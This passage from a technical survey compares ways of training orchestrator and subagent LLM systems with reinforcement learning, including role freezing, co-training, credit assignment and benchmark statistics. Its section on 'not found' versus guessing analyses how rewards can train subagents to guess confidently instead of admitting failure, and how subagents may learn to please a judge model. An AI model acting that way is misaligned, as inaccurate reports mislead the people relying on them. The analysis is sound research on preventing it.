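| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.2% | 50.8% | 53.1% |

Where alternating training beat single-agent training, it did so by 1 to 2.3 points. On tasks where a model judges other models' answers, it did worse for Qwen2.5-7B, scoring 70.2% against 72.4% for single-agent training. These comparisons also don't separate the benefit of alternating from the benefit of having two agents.

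A smaller experiment comes closer to comparing schedules. Wan and colleagues trained two variants of a multi-turn version on 133 mathematics problems. One used separate weights and switched roles every 10 steps, while the other used shared weights and updated both roles together. The shared variant learned noticeably faster, although both eventually got nearly every training problem right. Because the variants differed in both weights and schedule, either could explain the difference. A slower start is also expected when each role learns in only half the steps.

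Alternating updates worked better in the HiMAC experiments discussed earlier, but JoMoHa's long alternating phases ended in collapse. These results don't show that one schedule is best for every system, but they are a reason to be careful with long phases.

The brief-style example also shows why phase length matters. If the orchestrator's first phase stops when 70% of the briefs are detailed, the workers still gain by becoming exploratory, and further alternation reaches 0.80. If the phase continues until more than five-sixths are detailed, the workers gain by becoming literal, and full optimisation ends at 0.60. Short phases let each role respond before the other has fully committed. Alternating makes most sense with separate weights, particularly when simultaneous updates are unstable or memory allows training only one network at a time.

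A role's own reward can fall during a useful phase of training. *PilotRL* (2025) trains a planner and an executor in stages within one model. With Llama-3.1-8B, the planner's reward dropped temporarily while the reward for the whole system kept rising. The paper suggests that the planner was adapting to the executor's abilities. A developer who stopped training or restored an old checkpoint whenever one role's reward dipped might have lost that adaptation.

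### Training the workers first

The order of training matters in the brief-style example because only half of the initial briefs are detailed, which makes exploratory behaviour the workers' better response. Training the workers first raises success from 0.49 to 0.65, and the orchestrator then switches to short briefs, which raises it to 0.80. If 90% of the initial briefs were detailed, training the workers first would fail because they would learn to follow the briefs literally.

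Wan and colleagues also argue that the problem-solving agent should lead. If a planner leads and only asks for addition and subtraction, the other agent has no reason to learn anything else. Their argument uses a leader-follower game, in which the leader anticipates how the follower will respond. In the brief-style example, where the roles share a single reward, either role could lead successfully if it anticipated the other's response. The orchestrator would choose short briefs because it expected the workers to become exploratory. Ordinary alternating training doesn't give the orchestrator this foresight, because it scores each brief with the workers as they are now.

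*Memory Intelligence Agent* (Qiao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) uses a workers-first schedule for web research. The planner, Qwen3-8B, writes a search plan, and the executor, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, searches and writes the answer. The first stage freezes the planner and trains the executor to follow plans and use tools. The second stage freezes the executor and trains the planner to write plans and to revise them after seeing the executor's work.

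The executor's reward rose clearly during training, while the planner's rose more slowly. Qiao and colleagues attribute the difference to the planner's indirect feedback, since the planner affects the answer only through the executor. But the executor in their system writes the final answer, so it gets more direct feedback than an ordinary subagent would.

With the executor already trained, they compared three planners.

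| Planner | Seven benchmarks with images | Four text-only benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-32B | 48.6% | 48.6% |
| Trained Qwen3-8B | 51.0% | 50.3% |
| Same planner, with further training during the test | 53.6% | 53.5% |

A trained 8-billion-parameter planner beat an untrained one four times its size. In the last row, the executor stays frozen while the planner is still updated from graded attempts at the test questions, alongside a growing memory of earlier searches. These results support training the planner after the executor, but Qiao and colleagues did not try the reverse order or train both together.

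Workers-first training is a good choice when the workers cannot yet search competently or write usable reports, and when a developer can grade their work directly. The briefs in that first stage should vary in length and difficulty, because otherwise the workers may adapt too narrowly to the habits of an untrained orchestrator.

### Giving subagent updates a smaller weight

A developer can also let the subagents learn more slowly instead of switching their learning on and off. Their behavior then drifts less between updates to the orchestrator, and noisy credit for subagents does less damage. LEAD-RL does this by lowering the subagents' combined weight from 0.4 to 0.2. Wu and colleagues do not report a run with other weights, so their results cannot show how much this choice contributed.

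Slowing the workers' learning can lead to a worse result. In the example, when the workers start at 80% literal behaviour, simultaneous training reaches the 0.80 pair only if they learn more than 0.81 times as fast as the orchestrator. At 0.4 times, the orchestrator settles on detailed briefs before the workers have changed enough, and the system ends at 0.60. If the workers start at 90% literal, they must learn at least 1.44 times as fast as the orchestrator to reach the better pair.

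The loss weight is also an unreliable way to control how fast a role learns. Adam, a widely used optimiser, largely cancels a constant scaling of the gradient. If each role has its own network, multiplying the subagents' whole loss by 0.4 may hardly slow their learning, so the developer should lower their learning rate instead. If the roles share a network, the weight does change the balance between their gradients.

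A small weight suits subagents that are already competent and whose credit is noisy. But if the main problem is poor subagent work, a small weight may hold back the part of the system that most needs to improve.

### Training subagents for a frozen main model

A developer can also reverse orchestrator-only training by freezing the main model and training the tools that support it. In *Adaptation of Agentic AI*, Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025) call this agent-supervised tool adaptation, or T2. They define tools broadly, including search subagents, retrievers and memory systems. The frozen model uses the tool's output, and the quality of what the model then produces is the training signal for the tool.

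In a related case, *FORGE* (2026) trains a router that chooses how to supply evidence to a frozen host model. The trainer first runs the host with each of several options on labelled questions and records the scores and costs. The router learns from these records by imitation. It then makes several choices for each question, the host carries them out, and the trainer compares the results to calculate group-relative advantages. The router therefore learns what helps this particular host, which may differ from what a general relevance score would favour.

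Jiang and colleagues report that in retrieval tasks, T2 can match the accuracy of training the main agent while using far fewer examples. The evidence comes from separate case studies that may differ in other ways, so it is weaker than a controlled comparison. They also note that a developer can upgrade a subagent without retraining the main model, but that the frozen model's abilities limit the whole system.

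The same kind of ceiling therefore applies when the main model is frozen and the subagents are trained. In the brief-style example, if the main model always writes half its briefs in detail, training the subagents can raise success to 0.65 but no further. Subagents may also learn to compensate for the main model's weaknesses, for instance by writing very short reports because it overlooks facts in long ones. Those habits could become a handicap when someone replaces the main model.

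Access to the weights often determines which side to freeze. If the main model is available only through a company's interface, or serves many other products, training its subagents may be the only option. If the workers are closed models, the developer can train the planner instead. Qiao and colleagues did this with three closed executors, combining planner updates with the growing memory of past searches. Scores on HotpotQA rose by 6.4 points with GPT-5.4, 2.6 with Gemini 3 Flash and 1.7 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. These figures do not separate the effect of training the planner from the effect of the memory.

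## Measured comparisons of the two designs

Freezing the subagents lowers the best score a system could reach, but training rarely reaches that limit, so only experiments can show whether freezing hurts performance in practice. Four studies have trained the same system both ways, with conflicting results about which is better. Where they report scores, the difference between training one role and plain co-training could be due to chance.

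### Four direct comparisons

Hong and colleagues trained their M-GRPO system in two stages. Stage 1 used easy synthetic questions to teach both roles the answer format. Stage 2 used questions that the untrained system usually failed, and compared updating both roles with updating only the orchestrator. They also used a single agent with the subagent's tools as a baseline. Every 25 steps they tested the versions on GAIA (general assistant tasks), XBench-DeepSearch (open-ended research) and WebWalkerQA (questions that require navigating websites), averaging three runs. Co-training scored higher than orchestrator-only training on all three benchmarks throughout stage 2. It also earned the highest training rewards, followed by orchestrator-only training and then the single agent. The results are shown as curves with no table of scores, so it is hard to tell how large the gaps are relative to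 the noise.

Wu and colleagues used Ling-3-Flash and BrowseComp to compare three reinforcement-learning runs that started from the same supervised checkpoint and had the same data, software and execution budget. One run froze the subagents, one broadcast the team's advantage to every role, and one used LEAD-RL's gate.

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Planner Matters!*, found a result that favours training the orchestrator alone, with the other roles frozen. In their agent for operating websites, a planner sets the next sub-goal, an actor carries it out by clicking or typing, and a memory manager retrieves notes from past tasks. They trained the planner alone, the actor alone, or both as one shared network, using a judge model's score for the whole attempt as the reward.

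In the fourth study, JoMoHa, Wu, Lan and colleagues froze the model that writes the guiding program and trained the model that carries out the task. This is closer to freezing the orchestrator than to freezing the subagents.

| Method and test | One role trained | Plain co-training | Co-training with additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-GRPO, three research benchmarks | Lower | Not tested | Higher |
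| LEAD-RL, BrowseComp | 70.39% | 71.00% | 73.49% |
| *Planner Matters!*, four websites | 47.9% | 40.2% | Not tested |
| JoMoHa, ALFWorld | 90.5% | 88.5% | 97.0% |

Plain co-training, in which every role learns only from the team's result, does not clearly beat training the orchestrator alone in any row of the table. Co-training did better when it also used a judge's grades (M-GRPO), a judge's labels (LEAD-RL), or measures against drift (JoMoHa).

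The figures for *Planner Matters!* combine four websites with quite different results.

| Website | Planner trained | Actor trained | Both trained, shared network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 68.3% | 48.8% | 48.8% |
| Google Maps | 58.5% | 58.5% | 58.5% |
| Coursera | 38.1% | 31.0% | 42.9% |
| Allrecipes | 28.9% | 22.2% | 13.3% |

These percentages correspond to task sets of 41, 41, 42 and 45, so the trained planner solved 81 of 169 tasks and the jointly trained network solved 68. The difference is 7.7 points with a standard error of about 5.4, or only 1.4 standard errors from zero. Live websites add more noise. The paper gives two Allrecipes scores, 35.6% and 24.4%, for what seems to be the same untrained system.

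Joint training also changed two things at once. It trained the actor as well as the planner, and it made one network play both roles, whereas planner-only training left the actor with its own weights. Wu, Zhu and colleagues attribute the poor result to competing objectives within the shared network. They did not train two separate networks, which they estimate would take roughly twice the resources. The actor, which performs one click at a time, is also a simpler partner than a subagent that researches a question and writes a report.

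### How much of the LEAD-RL result could be chance

LEAD-RL provides the most detailed figures for an orchestrator with research subagents. The first row below is the model before any of this training.

| Version | Accuracy | Helpful reports | Harmful reports | Critical-path steps per question | Parallel speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 58.0% | Not reported | Not reported | 251 | 1.69× |
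| After supervised training | 72.50% | 27.1% | 12.9% | 403 | 1.35× |
| Orchestrator-only | 70.39% | 27.4% | 11.2% | 422 | 1.42× |
| Broadcast co-training | 71.00% | 21.2% | 13.8% | 323 | 1.39× |
| Gated co-training | 73.49% | 31.5% | 9.9% | 244 | 1.71× |

Supervised training contributed 14.5 of the 15.5 points that the best version gained over the untrained model. Reinforcement learning added at most one point, and two of the three runs ended below their starting checkpoint.

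BrowseComp has 1,266 questions. For a score near 72%, the standard error from sampling that many questions is

√(0.72 × 0.28 / 1266) = 1.3 points

For the difference between two independent scores, it is about 1.8 points.

| Gap | Points | Standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Gated over orchestrator-only | 3.10 | 1.7 |
| Gated over broadcast | 2.49 | 1.4 |
| Supervised over orchestrator-only | 2.11 | 1.2 |
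| Gated over supervised | 0.99 | 0.6 |
| Broadcast over orchestrator-only | 0.61 | 0.3 |

None of the gaps reaches the usual threshold of two standard errors. This calculation somewhat overstates the sampling error, because all the versions answered the same questions and some of the error cancels. The 2.49-point gap would reach two standard errors if the gated and broadcast versions disagreed (one right, the other wrong) on fewer than about 20% of questions. For the 3.10-point gap, the limit is about 30%. Wu and colleagues do not report how often the versions disagreed.

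The paper reports using the full benchmark but not how many times it was run. The scores can't come from one complete run each. With 1,266 questions, 917 correct answers make 72.43% and 918 make 72.51%, so a single run can't produce the reported 72.50%. The other three scores in the comparison are impossible for the same reason. The scores may be averages over several runs, which would reduce the error, or they may leave out questions on which the software failed. Leaving out those questions could bias the comparison if the versions with longer searches failed more often.

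Each version seems to have been trained only once, and another random seed might have changed the ranking. Repeating the benchmark would not measure this variation between training runs. The runs also differed in length, with 35 recorded updates for orchestrator-only training, 34 for broadcasting and 60 for LEAD-RL. All three used the same validation set to choose a checkpoint, but LEAD-RL may have had more checkpoints to choose from.

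LEAD-RL's validation accuracy rose by 6.78 points after the first update, but LEAD-RL beat the supervised checkpoint by only 0.99 points on the BrowseComp benchmark.

Orchestrator-only training also did slightly worse than supervised training in *Orchestra-o1* (2026), which describes a system for tasks that mix text, images, sound and video, with Qwen3-8B as the main agent. The main agent scored 26.3% untrained and 27.7% after standard GRPO. There was no co-trained version, so the weak result may have more to do with sparse rewards than with freezing the other agents. AgentFlow's planner gained 17.2 points while its helpers stayed fixed, so orchestrator-only training can work.

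### Search length and report quality

The differences in search length are much larger than those in accuracy. Gated co-training used 79 fewer critical-path steps per question than broadcasting, a reduction of 24.5%. Even if the standard deviation of the step count across questions were as large as its mean, the standard error of the difference would be only about 11 steps.

Supervised training lengthened the model's critical path from 251 steps to 403, and LEAD-RL then cut it by 39.5%, to 244. Most of that cut only reversed the earlier increase, so LEAD-RL returned the model to about its original search length while keeping the gain in accuracy.

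Unequal training lengths do not explain the shorter searches. Appendix figures from the training batches compare all three runs at update 30, after smoothing.

| Version at update 30 | Correct answers in training | Critical-path steps |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator-only | 50.1% | 296 |
| Broadcast co-training | 55.1% | 226 |
| Gated co-training | 55.2% | 132 |

At this point the two co-trained versions were equally accurate, but the gated one took 42% fewer steps. The five-point accuracy gap is weak evidence that co-training improves accuracy, because the questions differ from batch to batch and the orchestrator-only run started at a lower accuracy. The LEAD-RL run lasted longer than the other two. After about 50 updates, its critical path began to grow faster without a lasting gain in accuracy.

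Orchestrator-only training produced the longest searches, possibly because the orchestrator could not make its subagents more reliable and instead learned to send them out again or check more of their work. Wu and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for LEAD-RL, that better reports leave less to correct, but they did not measure this.

Broadcast co-training lowered the share of helpful reports from 27.1% after supervised training to 21.2% and slightly raised the share of harmful ones, which fits the credit problem described earlier. It still matched orchestrator-only training on accuracy, with a 23% shorter critical path, so final accuracy did not track report quality.

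The report figures are somewhat biased towards LEAD-RL, because DeepSeek V4 Pro labelled the reports for this table and also supplied the labels for LEAD-RL's gate. The subagents may have learned to write reports that this model labels favourably. Labels from a different model, or from people checking a sample against the sources, would give stronger evidence. DeepSeek V4 Pro also marked the final answers in training and testing, but comparing an answer with a reference leaves less room for this kind of bias.

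It is also unclear which weights the subagents ran on when Wu and colleagues tested the orchestrator-only version. If the updated model filled both roles, the score reflects the mismatch described earlier as well as the effect of freezing. The subagents' reports were about as good as those from the supervised checkpoint, so worse reports probably do not explain the lower accuracy. The orchestrator may still have adapted during training to reports that differed from those it received in the test.

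### Extra information in the co-trained versions

In M-GRPO, half of a subagent's reward comes from a language model's grade of its work, but the orchestrator-only version had no such grade. Co-training may have performed better because the subagents learned, because the grades provided more information about each attempt, or both. A version that trained the subagents on the final result alone would separate these explanations, but Hong and colleagues did not include one.

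LEAD-RL measures broadcast co-training with and without the judge's labels. Moving from frozen subagents to broadcast co-training added 0.61 points, and adding the labels contributed another 2.49. If the gaps are real, most of the benefit came from better credit assignment rather than from updating the subagents alone. However, the labels help only if the subagents are trained, so the second gain also depends on co-training.

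The frozen subagents in M-GRPO had also learned to write valid reports in stage 1. This makes the comparison fairer, since it does not penalise freezing for formatting errors, but it tests only whether to keep training the subagents after a warm-up. Freezing would probably do worse if the subagents started from a raw model.

The examples in the M-GRPO paper do not settle whether co-training works better than training the orchestrator alone, because they show improvements in the orchestrator's decisions, which orchestrator-only training could also have produced. One question asks where the fish from *Finding Nemo* had been found as a non-native species. Before training, the orchestrator's brief did not mention that pet owners had released the fish, and the system gave the wrong postcode. After training, the brief included this detail and the answer was right. On a puzzle about a Rubik's cube,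 the orchestrator twice sent a subagent to search before training. After training, it used its reasoning tool twice and a subagent once.

### Swapping roles after co-training

Xu and colleagues compared trained and untrained models on WideSearch's 200 tasks, with four attempts at each task. They did not train a version of WideSeek-R1 with frozen subagents.

| Item F1 | Single agent | Orchestrator with subagents |
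|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-4B | 20.1% | 31.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 28.1% | 40.0% |

Training added 8.0 points to the single agent's score and 8.8 to the multi-agent system's. Delegation added 11.1 points before training and 11.9 after it, so there is little sign here that training made delegation more valuable. The trained multi-agent system did much worse on stricter measures, scoring 15.3% when a whole row had to be right and completing only 0.4% of tables without an error.

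The trained multi-agent system also took far more turns, averaging 91 per task, against 23 for the untrained multi-agent system and 7 for the trained single agent, which was allowed up to 50. On ordinary question-answering benchmarks, where there is less to search in parallel, it beat the trained single agent by only two points (59.0% against 57.0%).

Xu and colleagues tested all four combinations of trained and untrained models as orchestrator and subagents, and found that training had improved both roles. Using the trained model as only the orchestrator or only the subagents raised item F1 by similar amounts, and using it in both roles worked best. Trained subagents helped more with whole rows and complete tables, which depend on every lookup being right.

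The swap test does not establish the paper's conclusion that joint optimisation is necessary for the best performance. It paired the trained orchestrator with the original subagents, but that orchestrator had trained with subagents that were improving alongside it, and had last worked with the original ones at the start of training. An orchestrator trained alone would have spent the whole run learning to manage the original subagents.

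In the notation used earlier, let o* be the co-trained orchestrator and w₀ the original subagents. The swap measures J(o*, w₀), and

J(o*, w₀) ≤ max over o of J(o, w₀)

The swap can therefore understate what an orchestrator could achieve with the original subagents. In the brief-style example, suppose co-training has reached the good pair of short briefs and exploratory workers, which has a success rate of 0.80. With the original workers, who are 80% literal, the new orchestrator has a success rate of only 0.40. This is worse than the untrained system's 0.49, although orchestrator-only training would reach 0.58 with the same workers. Someone who saw only the swap might conclude that training the orchestrator was useless.

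The swap is harder to interpret because the roles share one network. With 14 subagents, the orchestrator's own transcript contributed only about 7% of the update, so the trained orchestrator's weights had learned mostly from subagent transcripts. Some of the orchestrator's improvement may be general skill at reading evidence, which orchestrator-only training might not have taught it.

### What freezing saves in compute

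Freezing requires the fewest training resources of any regime in Zhang's classification, but how much it saves depends mainly on whether the roles share a network and how long rollouts take.

Training WideSeek-R1, a 4-billion-parameter model, took about 3,000 H100 GPU-hours. On 32 GPUs, the 150 training steps took roughly four days, or about 37 minutes each. Generating rollouts took nearly 90% of each step, and frozen subagents would still have to generate theirs. Leaving the subagents' transcripts out of the update could therefore save at most the remaining tenth, about 300 GPU-hours.

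In a system that generates rollouts and updates weights at the same time, without waiting for the slowest rollouts, updates would take a larger share of the compute, so freezing the other roles would save more.

Freezing a role saves more when the roles use separate networks. Training with the Adam optimiser commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, compared with 2 bytes to run the same model. For M-GRPO's 30-billion-parameter subagent, that is about 480 gigabytes instead of 60, not counting memory for its context. Freezing this subagent would free many of the 32 H800 GPUs on which Hong and colleagues trained it, but it would still need some of them to search and write reports.

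If the roles share a network, freezing every role but the orchestrator saves no training memory. Both designs train one network, and freezing also requires serving a frozen snapshot as a second set of weights.

Freezing the subagents can even make training slower if it leads to longer rollouts. At update 30, the critical path of orchestrator-only training was 2.2 times as long as LEAD-RL's. If waiting for tool calls takes up most of each step, that difference could outweigh the time saved on updates. However, LEAD-RL also has to run a judge. With 128 rollouts and up to 16 subagents in each, the judge may have to read as many as 2,048 reports per update, each with up to 24,000 characters of questions, briefs and evidence. The judge is also much larger than the model being trained.

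### What a fair test would hold constant

A fair test needs more than two versions. The following set would separate the main explanations.

| Version | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint in every role | The gain from any further training |
| Model trained as a single agent, then used in every role | Whether the gain requires training in the multi-agent system |
| Orchestrator-only training, tested with the old subagents and with the new weights | The effect of freezing, apart from any mismatch at deployment |
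| Subagent-only training | How much room for improvement the subagents had |
| Co-training on the team's result alone | The effect of updating both roles |
| Co-training with a judge | The effect of better credit |
| Orchestrator-only training with a judge that grades the briefs | Whether extra information can also help when the subagents stay frozen |

The conclusion can depend on how the single-agent baseline is run. Zeng and colleagues trained a workflow in which an orchestrator writes a plan, three workers attempt the problem and a synthesiser writes the answer. With separate adapters and a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the trained workflow scored 55.5% on mathematics, against 49.9% for one response from a model trained alone. But when they used the model trained alone in every role of the same workflow, it beat the trained workflow at all three model sizes. The workflow was useful, but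 training a model alone prepared it better for the workflow than training the roles together. Xu and colleagues already have a suitable single-agent model and could run this test without further training.

Zeng and colleagues found one exception, a workflow in which an evaluator sends answers back to a generator for up to two revisions. Joint training with separate adapters beat the single-agent baseline on mathematics at every model size. The evaluator learned when to ask for another attempt, and the generator learned to finish its work on the next turn. Co-training may therefore help more when the orchestrator and subagents exchange several rounds of messages than when each subagent reports once. A fair test should allow every version the same number of rounds. These experiments used no web tools, so the single-agent baseline may be weaker for research tasks.

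The versions should also have the same arrangement of weights. Otherwise, a comparison may measure the effect of sharing a network, as it may have done in *Planner Matters!*. Training length matters too. In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, a shared adapter did better early on and separate adapters did better later, so a short test could favour the design that loses in a longer one. *AlphaDiverse* (2026), on agents that search for trading signals, uses a sensible starting point for such tests. It trains either the planner or the model that carries out its plans, and keeps the other at its supervised checkpoint.

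Training runs with the same number of updates can use different amounts of compute, because rollouts differ in length. Developers should therefore compare scores both after equal numbers of updates and after equal GPU-hours, including the GPU-hours used by the judge. They should choose from the same number of checkpoints for every version, without using the final test questions to choose. In JoMoHa, the version with the frozen role scored 91.5% at its best checkpoint and 90.5% at a later one, so the choice of checkpoint alone can change a result by one percentage point. At test time, all versions need the same limits on tokens and critical steps.

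Finally, the test has to be large enough. If two versions disagree on a fifth of the questions, a 2-point gap equals two standard errors only with about 2,000 questions, more than BrowseComp contains. Repeated attempts at each question help by averaging out random failures, but repeated training runs matter at least as much. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs of the same method will typically differ by about 2 points. Zeng and colleagues, with one run per setting, treat differences below about 2 points as ties. By that standard, broadcast co-training and frozen subagents tie in LEAD-RL's comparison.

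## Whose outcomes enter each copy's updates

Broadcast co-training and frozen subagents tied on accuracy in LEAD-RL's comparison, but they reinforce different behaviour because the advantage of the same piece of text depends on different events under each method. Broadcast credit can reinforce a subagent's report because of what the orchestrator did after the subagent finished. Orchestrator-only training never reinforces the report, but it reinforces the orchestrator's brief based on what the subagent did after receiving it.

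### The update, instance by instance

Number the orchestrator 0 and its subagents 1 to n, and let sᵢ again be the score gradient of instance i's text. Leaving aside length weighting and limits on update size, every design described so far computes

update = A₀s₀ + A₁s₁ + … + Aₙsₙ

The designs differ in how they set the advantages. Freezing the subagents sets their advantages, A₁ to Aₙ, to zero, and broadcasting makes all the advantages equal. M-GRPO, LEAD-RL and RAO calculate a separate advantage for each subagent.

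Because the update is a sum, each instance can learn from a shared result without receiving gradients from the others. *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search* (2014) describes such a method for agents that see different parts of the world and all receive the same payoff. M-GRPO's two servers work in a similar way, so the orchestrator's mistakes can still affect the subagents' updates even though the roles run separately.

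An event can change an advantage without giving training any direction. For a single token under a shared reward,

expected update = average of (score gradient of the token × Q)

where Q is the average final reward given everything written up to and including that token. Anything that happened earlier adds only noise, because the token can no longer affect it. Later events matter if the token can change them or change how much they contribute to the result.

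In the national park example, the brief for Canterbury and the West Coast gets credit for the subagent's search, its report, the orchestrator's reading of the report and any second round of searches. The report gets credit for everything from the orchestrator's reading onwards. The final answer gets credit only for its score.

Parallel subagents cannot read one another's reports, but they still affect one another's updates. In the earlier example, three subagents are each accurate 90% of the time and must all be right. Raising one subagent's accuracy by one percentage point raises team success by 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 points. If another subagent's accuracy drops to 50%, the same improvement raises team success by only 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 points, so the first subagent's incentive to be accurate almost halves.

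The table lists the later events that affect each instance's update.

| Design | Orchestrator's text | A subagent's text |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen subagents (PARL) | The final result, including the effects of the subagents' work; early in training, also whether it launches subagents and whether they finish | No update |
| Broadcast credit (WideSeek-R1, MATPO) | The final result | The final result, including what the orchestrator and other subagents do |
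| Composite reward (M-GRPO) | The final result | The final result (weight 0.4), a grade for its own work (0.5) and its own format (0.1) |
| Gated credit (LEAD-RL) | The final result | The final result, unless a judge's label for its own report blocks the update |
| Own-task reward (RAO) | The final result, plus an optional bonus for the share of its subagents that succeed | Its own task, plus the same bonus if it launches subagents |

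Puppeteer, an earlier orchestrator-only system that Zhang summarises, is an especially clear example of the first row. Its orchestrator chooses which frozen subagent takes the next turn, and a central critic scores each choice against the result of the whole rollout. The orchestrator only chooses who acts, so training reinforces it entirely for what other instances do.

WideSeek-R1 has a smaller example of the same effect. Its orchestrator has no browser, so it can earn the small reward for browser use only by getting a subagent to open a page. One visit earns the reward for every instance.

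WideSeek-R1 also departs from pure broadcasting when the final answer has an invalid format. In that case, Xu and colleagues always train on the orchestrator's last turn, to penalise the formatting error, but they train on a subagent's transcript only if it overran a limit or got stuck repeating itself. A subagent that finished normally is therefore not penalised for the orchestrator's malformed table, though it still shares the penalty for a well-formatted wrong answer.

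### "Not found" or a guess

Suppose a subagent has to find the year a park was founded, and its searches turn up no reliable source. It can report "not found" or confidently guess a year. The guess is right 30% of the time, and for now the orchestrator always accepts it. After "not found", the orchestrator tries another approach, which succeeds 40% of the time, or only 20% if the orchestrator is weaker.

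If q is the probability that the subagent reports "not found", the team's success rate is

- with the stronger orchestrator: 0.4q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.1q
- with the weaker orchestrator: 0.2q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 − 0.1q

Broadcast credit therefore trains the subagent to admit failure when it works for the stronger orchestrator and to guess when it works for the weaker one, even though it has the same evidence in both cases. The cases differ only in the ability of the orchestrator, which acts after the subagent has finished.

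A reward for completing the subtask removes that dependence, but it favours the guess in both cases. If any answer counts as completion, a guess earns 1 and "not found" earns 0. If only correct answers count, a guess earns 0.3 on average and "not found" still earns 0.

| What determines the subagent's update | Stronger orchestrator | Weaker orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| Team result | "Not found" (0.40 against 0.30) | Guess (0.30 against 0.20) |
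| Any answer to its own brief | Guess (1 against 0) | Guess (1 against 0) |
| A correct answer to its own brief | Guess (0.30 against 0) | Guess (0.30 against 0) |
| M-GRPO's composite, if the grader rewards only correct answers | Guess (0.37 against 0.26) | Guess (0.37 against 0.18) |
| LEAD-RL's gate | "Not found" | Guess |
| Frozen subagent | No change | No change |

The M-GRPO result depends on how the grader scores an honest failure. If a guess earns an average grade of 0.3, reporting "not found" earns a higher composite reward than guessing when its grade exceeds 0.22 with the stronger orchestrator, or 0.38 with the weaker one. Hong and colleagues describe the grade as an assessment of how well the subagent carried out its subtask, which could mean a high or low grade for an honest failure. A developer who wants candid reports should specify a grade for unsuccessful searches in the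 rubric.

LEAD-RL's gate makes no difference here. Under Wu and colleagues' rubric, "not found" and a lucky guess are both neutral, so both keep the team's advantage. A confident wrong guess is harmful, but an orchestrator that accepts it also gets the answer wrong, so the gate has no positive update to block.

The gate starts to matter when the orchestrator checks reports. Suppose the stronger orchestrator catches a fraction c of wrong guesses, never rejects a right one, and falls back on its usual approach after catching an error. A guess then leads to success with probability

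0.3 + 0.7 × c × 0.4

This exceeds 0.4 once c is above about 0.36. Under broadcast credit, better checking can therefore train the subagent to guess, because a wrong guess no longer does much damage. If the orchestrator catches every wrong guess, guessing succeeds 58% of the time, compared with 40% for answering "not found".

With perfect checking and a subagent that guesses half the time, the average advantage of a guess (before dividing by the standard deviation) is 0.18 higher than that of "not found". If the judge confidently marks every wrong guess as harmful, the gate cuts this difference to about 0.04, so training still favors guessing, but much less. Under these assumptions, guessing is the better policy for the team. It causes problems when someone pairs the subagent with an orchestrator that doesn't check, or when users read its reports directly.

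Wu and colleagues also put a verifier between the subagent and the orchestrator. The verifier sends a report back for more work if the report's evidence is weak, which should stop some guesses from reaching the orchestrator. But the verifier is the same network as the subagent, with different instructions, so training that changes the subagent also changes the verifier.

LEAD-RL's published report labels cannot show whether broadcast training encouraged guessing, because the neutral label covers both cautious failures and lucky guesses. The share of neutral reports was 60% after supervised training and 65% after broadcast co-training. Counting cautious failures and lucky guesses separately on questions with no findable answer would be more informative.

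### What changes when the subagent is frozen

A frozen subagent keeps guessing as often as before, but the orchestrator can learn to treat its reports differently. If the subagent guesses half the time, the success rates are

| How the orchestrator treats guesses | Stronger orchestrator | Weaker orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts them all | 35% | 25% |
| Discards them all | 40% | 20% |
| Catches every wrong one and accepts the rest | 49% | 32% |

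If the orchestrator cannot tell its subagents' good guesses from bad ones, training favours discarding guesses when it has a good alternative and accepting them when it doesn't. If it can check guesses with little compute, training favours checking them whether or not it has a good alternative. A co-trained orchestrator can learn this too, but its subagents' habits will change as it learns.

The orchestrator can also change how often the subagent guesses without changing the subagent's weights. A brief might end with "Give one year, and do not reply that you could not find it." If this makes the subagent guess every time, the weaker orchestrator's success rate rises from 25% to 30%, so orchestrator-only training reinforces the instruction. Asking the subagent to admit failure would instead raise the stronger orchestrator's success rate from 35% to 40%.

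PARL's early bonus for finished subtasks could override that preference. *Kimi K2.5* does not say whether a "not found" report counts as finished. If it doesn't, and one subagent does all the delegated work, a guess earns an average of 0.3 + λ₂, where λ₂ is the bonus weight, while "not found" earns 0.4. Training would then teach even the stronger orchestrator to ask for guesses as long as λ₂ stayed above 0.1.

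### Re-running a rollout from the report

With broadcasting, the trainer estimates the value of a "not found" report by averaging over many unrelated rollouts. It could instead return to the point just before the report, insert each version of the report in turn, and rerun the rest of the rollout. According to *The Trace Is the State* (2026), earlier work on multi-agent learning assumed that such an experiment needed privileged access to the environment. When the text record contains the system's whole state, the trainer can resume from that record. This doesn't work if an agent has changed a file or website that the trainer cannot restore.

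In the example, re-running with the stronger orchestrator would reveal the 10-point gap between "not found" and the guess. It would still take a lot of compute, because the standard error of the gap falls to 10 points only after about 45 continuations of each version.

Other methods assign credit slightly differently. *The Trace Is the State* describes CCPO, which works on a chain of two agents and prompts the second again without the first's message. If the stronger orchestrator does as well with no report as with "not found", CCPO would give "not found" no credit and the guess −0.1. Training would then discourage the guess without directly reinforcing "not found". COSAC, another method in the same survey, splits the team's reward into one part per agent without scoring extra rollouts. A sum of separate parts can only approximate a case like that of the three reports, which all have to be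 accurate.

All these methods can assign credit more precisely than broadcasting, but they still credit a report according to what the orchestrator does with it. With the weaker orchestrator, re-running the rollout would therefore reinforce the subagent's guessing more precisely. Avoiding this requires a different objective, such as one that rewards a subagent for describing its evidence accurately, whatever happens next.

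### Influence that passes through the subagents

*Kimi K2.5* treats the subagents' outputs as "environmental observations rather than differentiable decision points". This accurately describes the update, but the orchestrator still has a reason to influence how its subagents behave, as a causal influence diagram shows. The diagram has nodes for an agent's decision, its reward and other relevant variables, with arrows from each node to those it influences. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses these diagrams to identify what an agent could have an incentive to observe or control.

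For a single decision, an incentive to control a variable is possible exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through that variable to the reward. Here the path is

brief → subagent's conduct → report → final answer → reward

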